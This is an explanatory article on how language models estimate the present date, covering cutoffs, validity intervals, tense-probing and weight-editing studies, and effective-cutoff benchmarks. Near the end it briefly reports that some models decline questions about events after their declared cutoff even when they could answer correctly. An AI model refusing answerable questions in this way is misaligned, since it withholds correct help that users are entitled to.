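# How Language Models Work Out the Current Date and Use It in Their Answers

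## Training cutoffs, present dates and answers that expire

A large language model, the kind of program behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, learns from text that its developer collects up to some date. People use the model for months or years afterwards. The delay doesn't matter for most questions, such as those about the boiling point of water or the plot of *Hamlet*, but the right answer to "Who is the prime minister of the United Kingdom?" depends on when someone asks.

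A model's knowledge cutoff is the date at which its training text ends, as its developer reports it. For Meta's LLaMA 2, the cutoff is September 2022. Liz Truss became British prime minister on 6 September 2022, so at most a few weeks of LLaMA 2's training text describe her as holding the office, while the previous three years of text describe Boris Johnson as holding it. Rishi Sunak had been prime minister for almost nine months when Meta released the model in July 2023. If someone asked LLaMA 2 on 10 July 2024 who the prime minister was, the correct answer was Keir Starmer, who had taken office five days earlier.

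The present date is the day the user asks the question. The elapsed time is the time between the cutoff and the present date, about 22 months in this case. The release date does not affect who is prime minister, but the elapsed time must be at least as long as the gap between the cutoff and the release, because the public cannot use a model before it is released.

The same user might instead have asked who was prime minister when Queen Elizabeth II died. That question is about 8 September 2022, so the answer is Truss whether somebody asks it in 2022 or in 2042. The reference date is the date for which someone wants an answer. If a question is in the present tense and names no date, its reference date is the present date. People normally talk this way, but such questions are hard for a language model because the answer depends on the present date, which the user hasn't given and the model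 may not know.

### The validity interval

Zhao, Brumbaugh and colleagues (2024), in *Set the Clock*, put this into a formal definition. A time-dependent question q comes with a list of triples (a, t_s, t_e). Here a is an answer, t_s is the date from which it is correct and t_e is the date on which it stops being correct. The stretch from t_s to t_e is the answer's validity interval. The valid answers at a time t are those whose interval contains t:

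A(q, t) = { a : (a, t_s, t_e) is on the list for q, and t_s ≤ t ≤ t_e }

A reply to q is correct at t if it belongs to A(q, t). Zhao and colleagues let t stand for the moment of asking. The formula works equally well for a question about the past if t is the reference date. For the British prime minister, three successive entries on the list are:

| Answer (a) | From (t_s) | To (t_e) |
|---|---|---|
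| Boris Johnson | 24 July 2019 | 6 September 2022 |
| Liz Truss | 6 September 2022 | 25 October 2022 |
| Rishi Sunak | 25 October 2022 | 5 July 2024 |

If t is 1 September 2022, the only valid answer is Johnson. On 1 October it is Truss, and on 1 November it is Sunak. On a handover day the formula returns two names, which is harmless. Dates that give only the year cause more problems. "Who was prime minister in 2022?" has three correct answers, so a test that scores replies by year, as Zhao and colleagues' does, can't be used to distinguish a model whose knowledge is current in November from one whose knowledge ends in August.

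The definition also lets us measure how changeable a question is by counting its distinct valid answers over a given period. The question "Who is the British prime minister?" has seven answers between 2000 and 2023. A question with only one answer is not time-dependent over that period. Zhao and colleagues kept only questions with five or more answers.

The definition assumes that both ends of every interval are known, which works for past facts, but nobody yet knows the end date of a fact that is still true. Newspapers from mid-September 2022 record the day Truss took office but not the day she left, because that had not happened yet. A model trained on text up to then may have learned all of it correctly and still give a wrong answer in November, because an interval that was open at the cutoff has since closed. To allow for this, the model needs to estimate the present date and how long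 facts of that kind usually last.

### Reported cutoffs in late 2026

Developers publish cutoffs in their documentation. The dates below come from Anthropic's *Models overview* and *Claude Fable 5*, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, and Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.8 Flash* (2026).

| Model | Developer | Reported cutoff | Elapsed time in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2, Opus 5.5, Sonnet 5.5 and Haiku 5.5 | Anthropic | June 2026 | 5 to 6 months |
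| GPT-6 Astra | OpenAI | 30 April 2026 | 7 months |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google | March 2026 | 8 to 9 months |
| Claude Fable 5 (an older model still in service) | Anthropic | January 2026 | 10 to 11 months |

The table does not include Google's newer Gemini 4 models. Google Cloud's *Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform release notes* state that Gemini 4 Carbon became generally available on 10 November and Gemini 4 Neon on 18 November, but do not give a cutoff for either.

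Many answers expire within half a year. One example is the answer to "What is the newest Claude Fable model?" Anthropic released Fable 5 on 9 June 2026. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.1* describes the release that followed on 1 September, and Fable 5.2 reached Google Cloud's customers on 9 November. The question therefore had three correct answers in five months. Fable 5 would struggle to give any of them, because its training text ends more than four months before its own release. Anthropic has also promised not to retire Fable 5 before 9 June 2027, so the same model has to serve people while the gap between the end of its training text and the present grows from more than four months to more than 16.

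A reported cutoff is best read as an outer limit. Anthropic warns in its help article *How up-to-date is Claude's training data?* that its models may lack information about anything that happened after their cutoffs. A model's knowledge can also end before that date. For each Fable model, Anthropic publishes one date for the end of the training data and another for the end of reliable knowledge, although the two are the same for Fable 5 and Fable 5.1. Google DeepMind says that users of Gemini 3.8 Flash can expect information up to March 2026 in some domains but may find that it stops at January 2025 in others. A model's effective cutoff for a given subject is the date up to which it shows real knowledge of that subject, and researchers have to estimate it by testing.

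### Temporal misalignment

Temporal misalignment is a mismatch between the period a model's knowledge reflects and the period in which people use it. *Time Waits for No One! Analysis and Challenges of Temporal Misalignment* (Luu, Khashabi and colleagues, 2021) reports an early, now dated, measurement of its effects. The study used GPT-2, a small predecessor of today's models that could do little without further training for a particular task. It covered eight tasks, with text from Twitter, scientific papers, news and restaurant reviews. For each task, the researchers kept the test material fixed in one period and varied the period of the training examples, so that any loss in performance came from the distance in time and not from a harder test.

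The losses varied widely between tasks. One task was to tell from a single tweet whether an American politician was a Republican or a Democrat. After training on tweets from 2020, GPT-2 scored 78.0 on other tweets from 2020. After training on tweets from 2015, it scored 48.4 on the same test, roughly the score expected from guessing. (The scores are F1, a measure running to 100 that penalises both false alarms and misses.) Luu and colleagues fitted a line through all such comparisons and found that the score on this task fell by 7.72 points for each year between the training and test data. On predicting a restaurant's star rating from the text of a review, it fell by only 0.26 points a year. Restaurant reviewers use much the same words from one year to the next, whereas the subjects politicians tweet about change. The balance of the political sample also changed. Republican tweets outnumbered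 Democratic ones by more than two to one in 2015, and by 2020 the ratio had reversed.

GPT-2 did just as badly in the other direction, when it was trained on examples from 2020 and tested on tweets from 2015. Adding more recent text helped only a little. When Luu and colleagues trained GPT-2 on additional unlabelled tweets from 2020 before training it on the 2015 examples, its score on the 2020 test rose from 48.4 to 50.8, still far below 78.0.

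These were sorting tasks, in which accuracy declines gradually over thousands of items, and the experimenters could retrain on examples from the right year. A chatbot's answer about who holds an office can become wrong all at once. "Liz Truss" was the correct name for Britain's prime minister on 24 October 2022, but not two days later. The person asking also cannot retrain the model. Zhao and colleagues add that a model may hold the newer answer and still give the older one, which GPT-2's sorting tasks could not show. LLaMA 2's answers to their questions best matched the facts of 2019, about three years before its cutoff.

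### What the benchmarks test

Researchers have built many sets of test questions about time, and most of them test one of three abilities. Some cover facts at a named date, such as the club a footballer played for in 2012. TempLAMA, by Dhingra and colleagues, does this for the years 2010 to 2020. Part of Zhang and Choi's SituatedQA also does it, by attaching a date to an ordinary question. Other sets cover the present. RealTimeQA, by Kasai and colleagues, draws on news quizzes and expects the answer that is correct when the question comes out. Zhao and colleagues count one answer per question in RealTimeQA and an average of 3.3 in TempLAMA. With only one answer per question, RealTimeQA can show that a system is out of date but not which year its answers come from. The third kind tests date arithmetic, such as counting the days between two dates or finding the weekday a date falls on, and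 requires no knowledge of events. A model can be good at any one of these and poor at the others, and only the questions about the present require the current date.

### Where a model can get the present date

Unlike a phone, a language model has no internal clock. Training adjusts billions of numbers, called weights, until the model predicts its training text well. The weights are then saved in a file and no longer change. To produce an answer, a computer combines the weights with the text in front of the model (its context), calculates a probability for each possible next piece of text, picks one and repeats the process. No step of this calculation uses the current time, so the same weights and context give the same probabilities in 2026 as in 2036.

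A model can therefore learn the current date in only three ways. Someone can write it into the context. The model can call a tool, such as a clock function or a web search, which adds the result to the context. Or the model can infer the date from whatever clues it has.

Adding the date to the context is easy, and developers who build on a bare model often have to do it themselves. In *importance of time information in gemini and current time handling*, the developer tanaikech (2025) asked Google's Gemini where it got today's date when generating content. The reply was that Gemini had no built-in clock and did not get the date from anywhere. A model's account of its own workings is weak evidence, because it is also text the model has learned to produce, but this account agrees with how such systems work. tanaikech then added the current time to the system instruction, Google's name for the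 system prompt, which is text that a developer places ahead of the conversation. tanaikech concluded that Gemini could then use the correct date.

In a thread on Google's developer forum, *Does the Gemini API natively know the current date*, a programmer whose application had to tell past events from future ones asked whether Google supplies a timestamp automatically. Another user thought it didn't. A third reported that in a project with many dates, which had to keep "today", "yesterday" and "now" apart, the model made mistakes even with the date in the system instruction. These are users' anecdotes, not a statement by Google, but they suggest that a model can have the date and still use it incorrectly.

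A search tool can do more than a line in the system prompt. OpenAI lists web search among the tools GPT-6 Astra supports, and Google Cloud offers Gemini 4 Neon a connection to Google Search. A search for the British prime minister may return both today's date and the current name, leaving the model little need to reason about elapsed time. But the developer has to switch the tool on. If the model decides when to search, it also has to identify that its answer may be out of date, and it has little basis for doing so if it treats its training cutoff as the present date.

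When a language model hasn't been given the date and has no tool to look it up, it has to infer it. Sometimes the conversation contains a clue, such as a dated email that the user pastes in or a mention of an event that the model's training text treats as still to come. Often there is no clue, and the model can reason only from its training text, using the latest events described there and any information about how long people keep using language models after their training cutoffs.

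## What year a model takes it to be

When nothing in the context gives the date, a language model still writes as if it were some particular year. The simplest way to find out which year is to ask the model. Another way is to check which tense it uses with different years. English speakers follow a past year with "there was" and a future year with "there will be", so the year at which the model switches from past to future tense marks the end of what it treats as the past.

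In *Do Language Models Consistently Encode the Current Year?*, van Adrichem, Bhaskar and colleagues at Stanford University (2026) tried both methods on the same models. They use "declarative current year" for the year a model gives when asked, and "associative current year" for the year at which its verbs switch from the past tense to the present or future. In chat models, both fall within about a year of the end of the training data. But the two come from different stages of training, and changing one usually doesn't change the other.

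### The tense test

The test gives a model the words "In [year] there", with a year filled in, and reads off the probability of each possible next word. After "In 1960 there", most of the probability should go to "was" and "were". After "In 2045 there", it should go to "is", "are" and "will". For each year y, the experimenter adds up the probabilities of "was" and "were" to get P_y(past), and those of "is", "are" and "will" to get P_y(present or future). The associative current year is the first year at which the past tense loses:

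ACY = the smallest y for which P_y(past) < P_y(present or future)

As a made-up example, suppose that after "In 2021 there" a model gives the past tense a probability of 60% and the other three words a total of 35%, and that after "In 2022 there" it gives them 45% and 50%. If the past tense was also more likely in every earlier year, the associative current year is 2022. The present and future count together because English often uses one verb form for both, as in "In 2025 there is an election scheduled". Other words could follow "there", but every model tested gave these five more than 90% of the probability, averaged over the years 1950 to 2050.

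Van Adrichem and colleagues found the same switch with six other openings, such as "In the magic show in [year], there magically", for which they counted a very large list of verbs. They also tried twelve sentences with the verb before the year, such as "The mood was celebratory in [year]" and the same sentence with "is". In these, the probabilities of both tenses rose towards the training cutoff and dropped sharply at it. This is weaker support, because a drop in both tenses may mainly reflect how rarely later years appear in the training text.

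The main results come from 13 base models, which have learned only to predict text, without the further training that produces a chat assistant. In the table, "1B" means one billion weights. The last column comes from a version of the test that includes the month, "In [year] [month] there".

| Base model | Training text ends | Tense switches (year) | Tense switches (month) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 1B and 1.4B | Sept 2020 | 2020 | Jan 2021 |
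| Pythia 6.9B | Sept 2020 | 2019 | July 2020 |
| GPT-NeoX 20B | Sept 2020 | 2020 | May 2020 |
| GPT-J 6B | Sept 2020 | 2019 | Nov 2020 |
| OLMo 7B | Feb/March 2023 | 2022 | Jan 2023 |
| Falcon-RW 7B | Jan/Feb 2023 | 2021 | May 2022 |
| RedPajama 7B | June 2023 | 2021 | Jan 2023 |
| OLMo2 1B | Dec 2023 | 2023 | Jan 2024 |
| OLMo2 7B | Dec 2023 | 2024 | Jan 2029 |
| Llama 3.2 1B and 3B, Llama 3.1 8B | Dec 2023 | 2022 | April 2023 |

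On average, the year test missed the cutoff by 0.85 years, or about ten months. It was exactly right for four models, early for eight and late for one. The month test missed by 0.75 years, but more than half of its total error comes from OLMo2 7B, which did not switch tense until January 2029. Without that model, the average falls below five months. An older method by Cheng and colleagues, which looks for the period whose text a model predicts best, missed by 2.71 years. This comparison is a little unfair to the older method, because Cheng and colleagues designed it to find the effective cutoff, which can be well before the reported one.

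To find where the switch comes from, the Stanford group studied the OLMo2 models, whose training data the Allen Institute for AI publishes. OLMo2 learns first from a large general collection of web text and then from a smaller, better-selected one. The group counted how often each tense followed the words "In [year] there" in samples of each collection. By these counts, the tense switches at 2020 in the first collection and at 2024 in the second. A looser count, of years and verbs anywhere in the same sentence, gave 2017 and 2023. The year at which the models switch tense also moved later between the two stages, from 2021 to 2023 in OLMo2 1B and from 2022 to 2024 in OLMo2 7B. It hardly changed within each stage, and it persisted through the later training that turns OLMo2 into an assistant.

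A table of word counts also has an associative current year, so the model's looks less like an estimate of today's date. The model has learned which verbs people write after which years. People wrote its training text before a certain date, so the pattern changes at about that date.

### Asking the model directly

The direct test uses ten prompts. Chat models get instructions such as "As of today, what is the year?" and "Write a story, starting with the current year." Base models do not reliably follow instructions, so they get text to continue, such as "Today, the year is". The declarative current year is the average of the model's most probable answers, rounded to a whole year.

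Base models do not give a consistent year. After the first stage of training, OLMo2 1B's answers averaged 2015 and OLMo2 7B's averaged 2016. The second stage added newer text, but OLMo2 1B's average fell to 2011. Its answers varied from prompt to prompt with a standard deviation of 15 years, and it gave its chosen year a probability of only about 6%. Yet its verbs were already switching tense at 2023.

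That changed with supervised fine-tuning, in which a model trains on example requests paired with the desired replies. Both OLMo2 models then answered every prompt with 2023, with average probabilities of 60% (1B) and 52.5% (7B). Later training made little difference.

Fine-tuning might have this effect because the model learns to answer questions, or because the examples mention 2023 more than any other year. To separate these explanations, van Adrichem and colleagues fine-tuned OLMo2 1B again on altered examples. They first deleted every example that contained a number of 1000 or more, which removed all years and left 76% of the data. The resulting model gave a year on nine prompts out of ten, and it was always 2021, with an average probability of 19%. A control model, fine-tuned in the same way on the unaltered examples, gave 2023 with an average probability of 47.5%. So practice at answering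 was enough to produce one consistent year, though not the right one. The comparison with the base model is imperfect because the prompt wording changed as well as the training.

Next the group kept all the examples but shifted the four-digit numbers in them by a fixed amount, so that 2023 became 2029 in one version, 1988 in another and 2223 in a third. Of the eight models made this way, seven gave exactly the shifted year and one was off by a year. A small model's stated year therefore depends heavily on the years in its fine-tuning examples. If those examples date from 2023, the model will keep answering 2023 in later years unless something in the context corrects it.

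### Inside the model

The two years also seem to depend on different parts of the computation. A model processes text in layers, and at each layer it holds a long list of numbers for every piece of text. In OLMo2 7B, the Stanford group searched that list for a single quantity, computed from its numbers, that controls the tense. They ran the model on two openings, such as "In 1950, there" and "In 3000, there", and copied only this quantity from the second run into the first. If the model then continued the 1950 sentence with a future verb, the quantity carried the information that sets the tense.

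The swap worked at the last piece of the year, from layer 4 to layer 22. Swapping a randomly chosen quantity gave the expected tense only 14% of the time, the share of pairs where both sentences called for the same tense anyway. Copying from phrases without a year, such as "In summary there", mostly failed. Copying from a sum containing 1789 worked more than 90% of the time in several early layers but less often in later ones, so the early layers apparently treat any year-like number as a year.

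The researchers also switched off small parts of the computation. The tense changed most when they disabled early layers at the year and late layers at the end of the phrase. Models recall ordinary facts in much the same way. Early layers collect information about the subject, and later layers read out the attribute needed to complete the sentence. Here the year corresponds to the subject and the tense to the attribute.

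The group found no regular pattern when it applied the same procedure to the direct question. It asked for today's date and for the current year, each as a full question and as a bare label for the model to complete, such as "Current year:". It tried every form with ten different sets of worked examples in front. The important words and layers varied with the wording. Often the most important position was the first word, even when that word had nothing to do with time, probably because models tend to direct a lot of attention to the start of any text.

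This is only moderate evidence that the model has two separate notions of the present. The tense prompt gives a year and tests the model's choice of verb, while the direct question asks for the year without giving one, so some difference in the machinery would be unsurprising even if both tasks used the same estimate of the date. The direct-question measurements also tracked only the first three digits of the answer, such as "202", so they could not detect a change from 2021 to 2023. A better test is to change the year the model assumes in one task and see whether the year it assumes in the other changes too.

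### Three attempts to change the year

van Adrichem and colleagues tried this on OLMo2 1B in three ways. The easiest was a system prompt that read "The current year is", followed by a target year. They used every target from 1900 to 2250, 351 in all. An ordinary fine-tuned model repeated the target correctly 50.7% of the time. A model whose fine-tuning had included the line "The current year is 2023" did so 94.6% of the time, even though 2023 was the only year it had seen there.

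Verb tense barely changed. In the model with the specially trained system prompt, the tense switched at the target year for six of 351 targets (1.7%). Even that figure overstates the effect, because the switch always stayed between 2019 and 2030, close to where the tense already switched. The prompt could therefore succeed only for the dozen targets in that range.

The second method was the fine-tuning on shifted years described above. The third was to edit the weights directly. The group used ROME, which rewrites a single fact by altering one layer, to change the stated year. They used MEMIT, which rewrites many associations at once across several layers, to change the tense. They taught the model pairs of years and tenses with phrases such as "In [year] he" and then tested it with "there" in place of "he". The table gives the year at which the tense switched after each attempt.

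| Target year | System prompt | Shifted fine-tuning | Weight edit aimed at stated year | Weight edit aimed at tense |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1988 | 2022 | 2020 | 2023 | 1988 |
| 2005 | 2020 | 2020 | 2023 | 1999 |
| 2008 | 2020 | 2020 | 2022 | 2005 |
| 2017 | 2020 | 2020 | 2022 | 2017 |
| 2029 | 2029 | 2029 | 2022 | 2029 |
| 2041 | 2024 | 2040 | 2020 | 2041 |
| 2058 | 2030 | 2050 | 2022 | 2060 |
| 2223 | 2023 | 2022 | 2020 | 2223 |

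Shifted fine-tuning could not move the switch to any year before 2020. Pre-training contains a great deal of text about 2005 in the past tense, and fine-tuning on a much smaller set of examples probably cannot outweigh it. Moving the switch forward looks easier, since it landed at 2040 for a target of 2041 and at 2050 for a target of 2058. But the crossing point hides a problem, which a second measure picks up. For each year from 1900 to 2250, take the probability that the model gives to the correct tense, counting as past every year before the target:

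ACE = the average over all years of −log P_y(correct tense)

A perfect model scores 0, and one that always splits its probability evenly scores about 0.69. The models shifted to 2041 and 2058 scored 1.24 and 1.52, worse than an even split. They give the past tense the higher probability in every year before the crossing, so much of the error must come from later years, where they still give it a high probability. Fine-tuning seems to have made the past tense more likely for future years without moving a sharp boundary between the tenses.

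The two weight edits show most clearly that the year a model states and the year at which its tense switches can change independently, at least in this one small model. After the edit aimed at the stated year, the model gave the target year in all eight cases, but its tense still switched between 2020 and 2023. After the edit aimed at tense, the switch came within six years of every target and the pattern was nearly perfect, with ACE scores of 0.10 or less, but the model still answered 2022 or 2023 when asked the year.

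The edits do not show that the year boundary a model uses for tense and the year it gives when asked directly must always be independent. The tense edit changed the association for most of the years between the old boundary and the new one, which is closer to changing many separate entries than changing a single stored date, so there is no obvious reason for it to alter the answer to a direct question. The study reports no attempt to make both edits in the same model.

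### Gemma and Qwen

The group lacked the computing power to fine-tune or edit larger models, so they tried only the system prompt on these. They gave the same 351 targets to OLMo2 7B and nine chat models from Google's Gemma 3 and Alibaba's Qwen 3.5 families. The percentages are rates of exact matches.

| Chat model | Stated year matches target | Tense switches at target |
|---|---|---|
| OLMo2 7B | 100% | 15.7% |
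| Gemma 3 1B | 28.8% | 1.4% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 23.1% | 39.9% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 98.6% | 31.1% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 29.6% | 25.6% |
| Qwen 3.5 0.8B | 57.0% | 0.3% |
| Qwen 3.5 2B | 34.5% | 36.2% |
| Qwen 3.5 4B | 100% | 0.6% |
| Qwen 3.5 9B | 100% | 1.1% |
| Qwen 3.5 27B | 100% | 53.3% |

Qwen 3.5 4B and 9B fit the original finding almost perfectly. They always state the year given in the prompt, but their verb tense almost never follows it. Other models fit less well. In Qwen 3.5 27B, the largest Qwen model tested, verb tense followed the prompt exactly for more than half of the targets. In Gemma 3 4B and Qwen 3.5 2B, verb tense matched the target more often than the stated year did, the reverse of the pattern in OLMo2 1B.

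A system prompt can shift the tense in some models, but not reliably. Size alone doesn't explain which ones, because Gemma 3 27B did worse than Gemma 3 12B on both measures. The scores count only exact matches, so an answer one year off the target counts the same as one that didn't change at all. All these models are also small compared with the commercial systems in general use. The 1.7% figure comes from a model with one billion weights, so it would be a mistake to quote it as a fact about language models in general.

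### Whether the tense affects real answers

A model can make a statement false just by failing to update its tense. If the system prompt gives the year as 2026 and the model writes "In 2024 there will be an American presidential election", the statement is false because the election has already happened. This can only happen with years between the one the model associates with the present and the actual date, but that is also the period people ask about when they want news.

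It would be more serious if the tense boundary also decided which facts a model treats as current. The Stanford study contains evidence against this. The group asked OLMo2 models for the latest instance of 18 recurring things, such as the host city of the most recent Summer Olympics, in three wordings each. If the answers came from the same sense of the present as the verbs, they should have clustered around 2023. The base models gave the answer that was current in 2023 for only 4% of prompts, and a real but older one for 81%. Fine-tuned models declined to answer 54% of the time and were current for 25%. (Zhao and colleagues' finding that LLaMA 2's answers lagged its cutoff by about three years fits this pattern.)

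In another test the researchers replaced the year with an event, as in "During the Winter Olympics in Milan and Cortina, there". Those Games took place in 2026, more than two years after OLMo2's training text ends, yet the models still preferred the past tense. The models applied their associative current year to years written in digits but not to events, so they weren't using it as a general notion of "now".

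A possible reason comes from Niwa, Kaneko and Inui (2026), *Tracing How Language Models Integrate Temporal Anchors into Factual Recall*. They compared prompts such as "In 2010, Cristiano Ronaldo played for" (Real Madrid) with the same prompt for 2020 (Juventus). In four models with seven or eight billion weights, they copied the internal state at the player's name from one prompt to the other, and the prediction shifted towards the other year's club. They then estimated a generic version of the change between the years from other subjects and applied that instead, but it reproduced at most about a quarter of the effect. Most of a named year's effect on a factual answer is therefore specific to the person or thing in question, but in OLMo2 7B one quantity could switch the tense for any year. Moving the tense boundary would not obviously change which club or prime minister the model names.

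Two other studies suggest that models handle tense and facts independently, though neither proves it. In *Does Time Have Its Place?*, Park, Yoon and colleagues (2025) disabled one or two attention heads, components that pass information between words, in each of three models. Scores on facts tied to a year fell by 2.6 to 9.4 points, while scores on unchanging facts moved by less than one point. *Steering Language Models in Multi-Token Generation* (2025) reports that tense has its own direction in a model's internal states, and that adjusting it changes the tense of the generated text. Running the tense test with Park and colleagues' heads disabled would help show whether tense and facts are independent.

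There is also evidence that one internal change can shift a model's language and ideas together. In *Time Travel Engine*, An, Liu and colleagues (2026) averaged a model's internal states while it wrote in the style of a past era, subtracted the average for modern writing, and added the difference while the model answered ordinary prompts. When they used the difference for English of 1500 to 1700, the model began to write "thou" and "hath", and the ideas in its answers moved towards those of the period. If a similar difference separated 2023 from 2026, verb tense might well shift together with facts. But the result may not carry over to the current year, because the language and outlook of 2023 hardly differ from today's, unlike those of 1600.

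A date in the prompt can change a model's factual answers. In *Can Prompts Rewind Time for LLMs?*, Gao, Zhang and colleagues (2025) told GPT-4o, Llama 3.1 405B and DeepSeek-V3 to act as if their knowledge ended at an earlier date. The models changed their answers about 82.5% of the time on direct questions, such as who the American president was, but only 19.2% of the time when a later event affected the answer indirectly. For example, a model told that its knowledge ends in 2018 should answer that the Tokyo Olympics will be held in 2020, because nobody yet knew that a pandemic would delay them to 2021. DeepSeek-R1 and OpenAI's o3, which reason at length before answering, changed their answers between 48% and 72% of the time on such indirect questions.

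Having the model write out the date also helps. In *Can LLMs Be Constrained to the Past?*, Asai, Lin and colleagues (2026) had models restate the imposed cutoff in one short sentence before answering. The rate of correct answers on the indirect questions rose from 39.0% to 53.2% for Llama 3.3 70B and from 50.5% to 64.6% for GPT-4o. A year the model has just written becomes part of its context and can shape the words that follow, so the declarative current year is useful even if it is easy to change.

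Changes of a few points after a new date line need more cautious interpretation. In *Dating the Model*, Sanz-Guerrero, Bui and colleagues (2026) found that changing only the date in the system prompt moved one model's score on school-level mathematics by up to 14 points, with no pattern in which dates helped. The changes that Gao and colleagues measured on direct questions are too large, and too consistently in the expected direction, to be explained by this effect.

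Models often give outdated facts even when the system prompt states the current date. On 1 July 2025 Vietnam merged its 63 provinces into 34. In *ViAdminShift*, Phan and Nguyen (2026) found that at least 20 models knew about the reform, but 14 of these gave only the new province for at most 11% of plain questions about old addresses. In a small follow-up with 80 addresses, they put the current date in the system prompt and turned reasoning off. Ten of twelve models still gave only the old province for 68% to 100% of the addresses. With reasoning on and an "as of" date in the question, seven of eight models never gave only the old province.

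The outdated provinces closely resemble OLMo2 1B's outdated verb tenses. In both cases, the model has the date but still follows the patterns of older text. Verb tense is unlikely to cause the province errors, since Vietnamese verbs do not change form for tense. Both errors more plausibly come from the volume of older text in the training data.

Some answers do not assume any current year. A post on the forum LessWrong, *was barack obama still serving as president in december*, describes asking GPT-4o, GPT-5 with minimal reasoning, Claude and Gemini whether something was true in a given month, without naming the year. A person would take "December" to mean the most recent one. The models tended to answer yes about Obama, and in one example a model said yes when asked whether any mammoths were still alive in December. The post reports few systematic tests, but a model with a fixed sense of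 the current year, even a wrong one, should not have given these answers.

The evidence suggests that the associative current year is a trace of the training text, and that it causes wrong tenses but probably not outdated facts. Asking the edited OLMo2 models factual questions would test this directly. Their verbs switch tense at 2017 or 2029 while their stated year stays at 2022 or 2023, so any change in their answers about office-holders or recent events would suggest that the tense associations affect factual answers too. However, a model of that size knows too few recent facts for the test to reveal much, and nobody has yet made the same edit in a large model.

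## Estimating the date when nobody has stated it

When asked what year it is, a language model gives a year near its training cutoff. The year at which its verbs change tense is also near the cutoff, so neither is a good guide to the present date. A model with no date in its context can make a better estimate by reasoning from how developers train, release and retire language models.

People keep writing about a period for years after it ends, so a model's training text has little coverage of the last few months before its cutoff. A model that estimates its cutoff from how much it learned about each period will therefore tend to place it too early. The developer then takes some months to release the model, and people go on using it for a year or more. So the current date is probably later than the training text suggests, perhaps by more than a year.

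### Where a model's knowledge runs out

Suppose a model's training text ends in January 2026. By then, a murder trial from January 2024 has had two years of appeals, documentaries and passing mentions, while one from December 2025 has had a few weeks of news reports. The model should have learned more about the older trial, and less about events close to the cutoff in general.

Cheng, Marone and colleagues (2024), in *Dated Data*, introduced the term "effective cutoff" and a way to estimate it without seeing the training text. They took about 5,000 of Wikipedia's most edited articles and collected a version of each for every month from April 2016 to April 2023. For each version they computed the perplexity, which measures how badly a model predicts a text:

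perplexity = exp( −(1/N) × Σ log p(wᵢ | w₁ … wᵢ₋₁) )

N is the number of pieces of text, and p is the probability the model gave each piece after reading the ones before it. A model usually has a lower perplexity on text it saw in training. Cheng and colleagues averaged the perplexities for each month, leaving out the most extreme 5%. The month with the lowest average is the model's effective cutoff for Wikipedia.

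For three older model families (Pythia, GPT-J and GPT-Neo), the lowest point was March 2020, the date of the Wikipedia copy in their training text. For RedPajama it was mid-2019, although that model's training text includes a Wikipedia copy from March 2023. More than 80% of the Wikipedia articles in RedPajama's training text were versions from before 2023.

Cheng and colleagues traced the old versions to two causes. Developers get most of their text from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, and a 2023 crawl still contains many pages that nobody has updated since 2016. Developers also try to delete duplicates, but their software misses near-copies. Two versions of the article on the Qing dynasty survived in one collection because their footnote numbers differed.

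A comparison between two versions of Pythia supports this explanation. One was trained on text that includes the March 2020 version of Wikipedia three times. The other was trained with the repeats removed, and its effective cutoff was earlier because older copies of Wikipedia from the web had more influence.

These results only partly support the first step of the argument. They show that a model's knowledge can be much older than its cutoff, but this happens because old text survives, not because there is little text about recent months. The researchers also tested 500 *New York Times* articles from each month. Perplexity on these articles began to rise in early 2020, just when the models' web text ended, with no sign of an earlier effective cutoff.

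The method also needs a model's internal probabilities, which companies often don't release. In Ai2's *Tracing knowledge cutoffs* (2025), Marone says the group analysed some closed models too but could not verify the findings.

Pęzik, Kaczyński and colleagues (2025), in *LLMLagBench*, avoided this problem by asking models questions about the news. They collected about 80,000 news items from 2021 to 2025, had a language model draft about 8,400 questions from them, and picked 1,713 by hand. Each question concerns something nobody could reliably have predicted, such as who was shot outside a New York hotel on 4 December 2024, so they rejected questions like the date of Cinco de Mayo in 2021.

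A second run of the language model graded every answer from 0 to 2 by how well it matched the correct one. Its grades agreed well with those of two human graders (0.81 and 0.83 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement). The researchers then put the grades in date order and used an algorithm called PELT to find sudden drops. In its usual form, PELT cuts the series into segments so as to minimise

Σ (grade − average grade of its segment)² + β × (number of cuts)

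The first term favours many short segments, each containing similar grades, and the penalty β stops the algorithm from cutting at every small fluctuation. Each remaining cut is a point where the model's knowledge, or part of it, may end.

The table compares these cuts with the cutoff each developer declares and the one each model gives when asked.

| Model | Developer's date | Model's own answer | Measured drops |
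|---|---|---|---|
| Grok-4 (xAI) | Nov 2024 | Oct 2023 | Nov 2024, Jan 2025 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | Jan 2025 | April 2024 | Feb 2023, Dec 2024 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | Jan 2025 | July 2024 | March 2024, June 2024 |
| Gemma 3 27B | Aug 2024 | Nov 2023 | Feb 2023, May 2024 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | Dec 2023 | Dec 2023 | Feb 2023, Sept 2023 |
| GPT-4o | Oct 2023 | Oct 2023 | Oct 2023 |
| GPT-OSS-120B (OpenAI) | July 2024 | Sept 2021 | Sept 2023 |

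The study covers 23 models with a declared cutoff. Of these, 17 gave a cutoff date earlier than the developer's, six gave the same date, and none gave a later one. The median answer was nine months too early. The last drop in measured knowledge also tended to come before the declared cutoff, but by a median of three months. It came earlier in 17 models, in the same month in three, and later in three.

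So models place their cutoffs too early, but thin coverage can explain only part of the error. GPT-OSS-120B gave September 2021 as its cutoff, although its knowledge of the news extended two years past that date. September 2021 is the cutoff of GPT-3.5, the model behind the original ChatGPT, so GPT-OSS may have learned the date from text about ChatGPT or written by it.

Claude Sonnet 4 shows what a gradual thinning of coverage might look like. Its average grade was 1.25 up to February 2023, then 0.93 until December 2024, then 0.05. Pęzik and colleagues suggest that such middle periods reflect separate stages of training. But at least eleven models from nine developers have their first drop in February 2023, and nine companies are unlikely to have ended a training stage in the same month. If thin coverage were the cause, the drops would also have come at different dates, each a little before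 the model's own cutoff. A change in the questions, or in the public web text they all use, seems more likely. Grok-4 shows no early thinning, with grades of about 1.7 from the start of 2021 to late 2024.

Refusals also complicate the measurements, because some models decline to answer questions about events after a declared date even when they could answer correctly. Their scores then fall as if the knowledge were missing. On the other hand, *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (2025) warns that a model's knowledge can extend a few months beyond its stated cutoff, partly because developers collect some training material, such as users' ratings of answers, after they collect the main text.

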